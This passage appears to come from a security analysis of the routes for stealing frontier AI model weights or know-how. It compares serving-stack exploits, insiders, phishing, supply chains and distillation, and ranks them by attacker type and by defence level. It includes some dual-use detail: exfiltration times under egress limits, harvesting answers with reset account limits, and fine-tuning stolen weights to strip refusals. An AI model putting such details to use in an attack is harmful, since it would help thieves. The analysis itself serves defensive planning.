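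Ding took details of Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one computer for training and serving models, but the Justice Department did not list weights among the secrets. The case shows that an employee could remove confidential material for most of a year, but not that he could have removed a model. If the 2,000 pages came to 20 megabytes, sending them under an egress limit of 25 kilobits per second would have taken less than two hours, while several terabytes of weights would have taken far longer.

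Documents like these could also make a serving stack easier to attack. An outsider normally has to guess how a laboratory arranges its machines, unless an insider explains it.

### Copying the answers instead

A rival company might not need the weights if it can use distillation, which means training its own model on answers bought from the original. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements about large copying campaigns of this kind. For a company that mainly wants a competitive product, buying answers is safer than breaking into a data centre and doesn't require a flaw in the serving software.

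RAND nevertheless gave this method some of its lowest scores, with a 2 for syndicates and a 3 for the most capable states. That makes sense if success means obtaining something equivalent to the original model. An imitator gets an approximation, needs its own base model and computers, and can learn only from the original's outputs. Someone who wants the dangerous abilities that a laboratory has trained its model not to show would get mostly refusals. The stolen weights would contain those abilities, and further training could remove the refusals.

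The objection is therefore strong against the claim that rival companies will attack through the serving stack, but weak against the same claim about criminals or hostile states. An attacker can also combine the two methods. RAND notes that someone with an employee's login might reset the limits on a customer's account and then collect answers beyond the usual cap.

### Stealing the know-how

Instead of stealing the weights, a thief could steal the methods for making them. In its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND argued that these methods need protection of their own. They include ways of designing, training and running models that improve performance or reduce cost. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained a full year's worth could train an equally good model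 with about a third of the computing.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which will soon be out of date. A training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. This makes know-how most valuable to states and large companies. A criminal gang could hardly use such knowledge, but could sell it.

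Know-how is also much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are in documents, code, chat messages and people's heads. An engineer can give away an important method in a short conversation. RAND lists 44 ways of stealing insights, six of them new, including questioning staff and recruiting former employees. The experts it consulted consistently named human sources as their greatest concern. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, careless settings and former employees.

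The serving stack matters little here, except that its code contains valuable techniques for making models run faster. An intruder on a model server might be able to copy that code in seconds, however strict the egress limit. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### Which route is the weak point

"Weak point" can mean the easiest route to the weights, the least defended one, or one that nobody can close while the model is commercially available. The judgements below use all three meanings and concern a frontier laboratory.

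| Route | Easiest? | Least defended? | Impossible to close while the model is on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Sometimes, for skilled outsiders | Unknown | Yes, but the laboratory can narrow it |
| Stolen credentials | Yes, where logins are weak | Probably not | Partly, since some staff must have access |
| Insiders | Yes, for people already inside | Possibly | Partly, for the same reason |
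| Supply chain | About as easy as serving software | Unknown | Yes, since nobody writes everything themselves |
| Copies held by partners | Yes, if they exist | Possibly | No, unless partners host the model |
| Copying answers | Yes, for a rival that wants a similar product | Unknown | Yes, but the laboratory can limit it |

There is very little public evidence about which route laboratories defend least. The best evidence is that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, but made no comparable exclusion for flaws in serving software. This suggests that the company regarded insiders as a gap, though it doesn't prove that its serving software is safer.

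Serving software is most clearly a route under the last meaning, but even there it is not the only one. A laboratory that sells a model's answers has to let customers collect them.

### How defences change the order

Suppose a crime syndicate has a 90% chance of getting closer to the weights by phishing and a 70% chance through the machine learning stack, which fits the scores of 5 and 4. The laboratory then issues security keys and requires a second person's approval for access to weights. If these measures cut the chance of success by phishing tenfold, to 9%, the serving stack becomes almost eight times as likely to work, although the stack itself has not changed. If moving the decoders to machines without weights also cuts the stack's chance tenfold, to 7%, the two routes are about level again. The reductions are invented, but the pattern is probably real, because a determined attacker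 will try whatever the laboratory has neglected.

| Attacker | Company with SL1 defences | Staff access tightly controlled, decoders beside the weights | Decoders isolated as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Unpatched software or phishing | Probably no good route | Probably no good route |
| Crime syndicate | Phishing | Serving stack or a software supplier | A software supplier or bribery |
| Disloyal employee | Their own access | Their own access, with an accomplice | Their own access, with an accomplice |
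| Rival company wanting a similar product | Copying answers | Copying answers | Copying answers |
| State with a top-priority operation | Almost any | Several | Several, including planted staff |

These are judgements about the likeliest route in each case. The serving stack is the likeliest route only for a crime syndicate attacking a laboratory that has secured its staff's access but not its decoders. That situation is quite plausible, because security keys and approval rules are standard products and procedures, while separating a decoder from a model server means redesigning the service. A laboratory that secures staff access first, as is usual, may well go through a period when its serving stack is the best way in.
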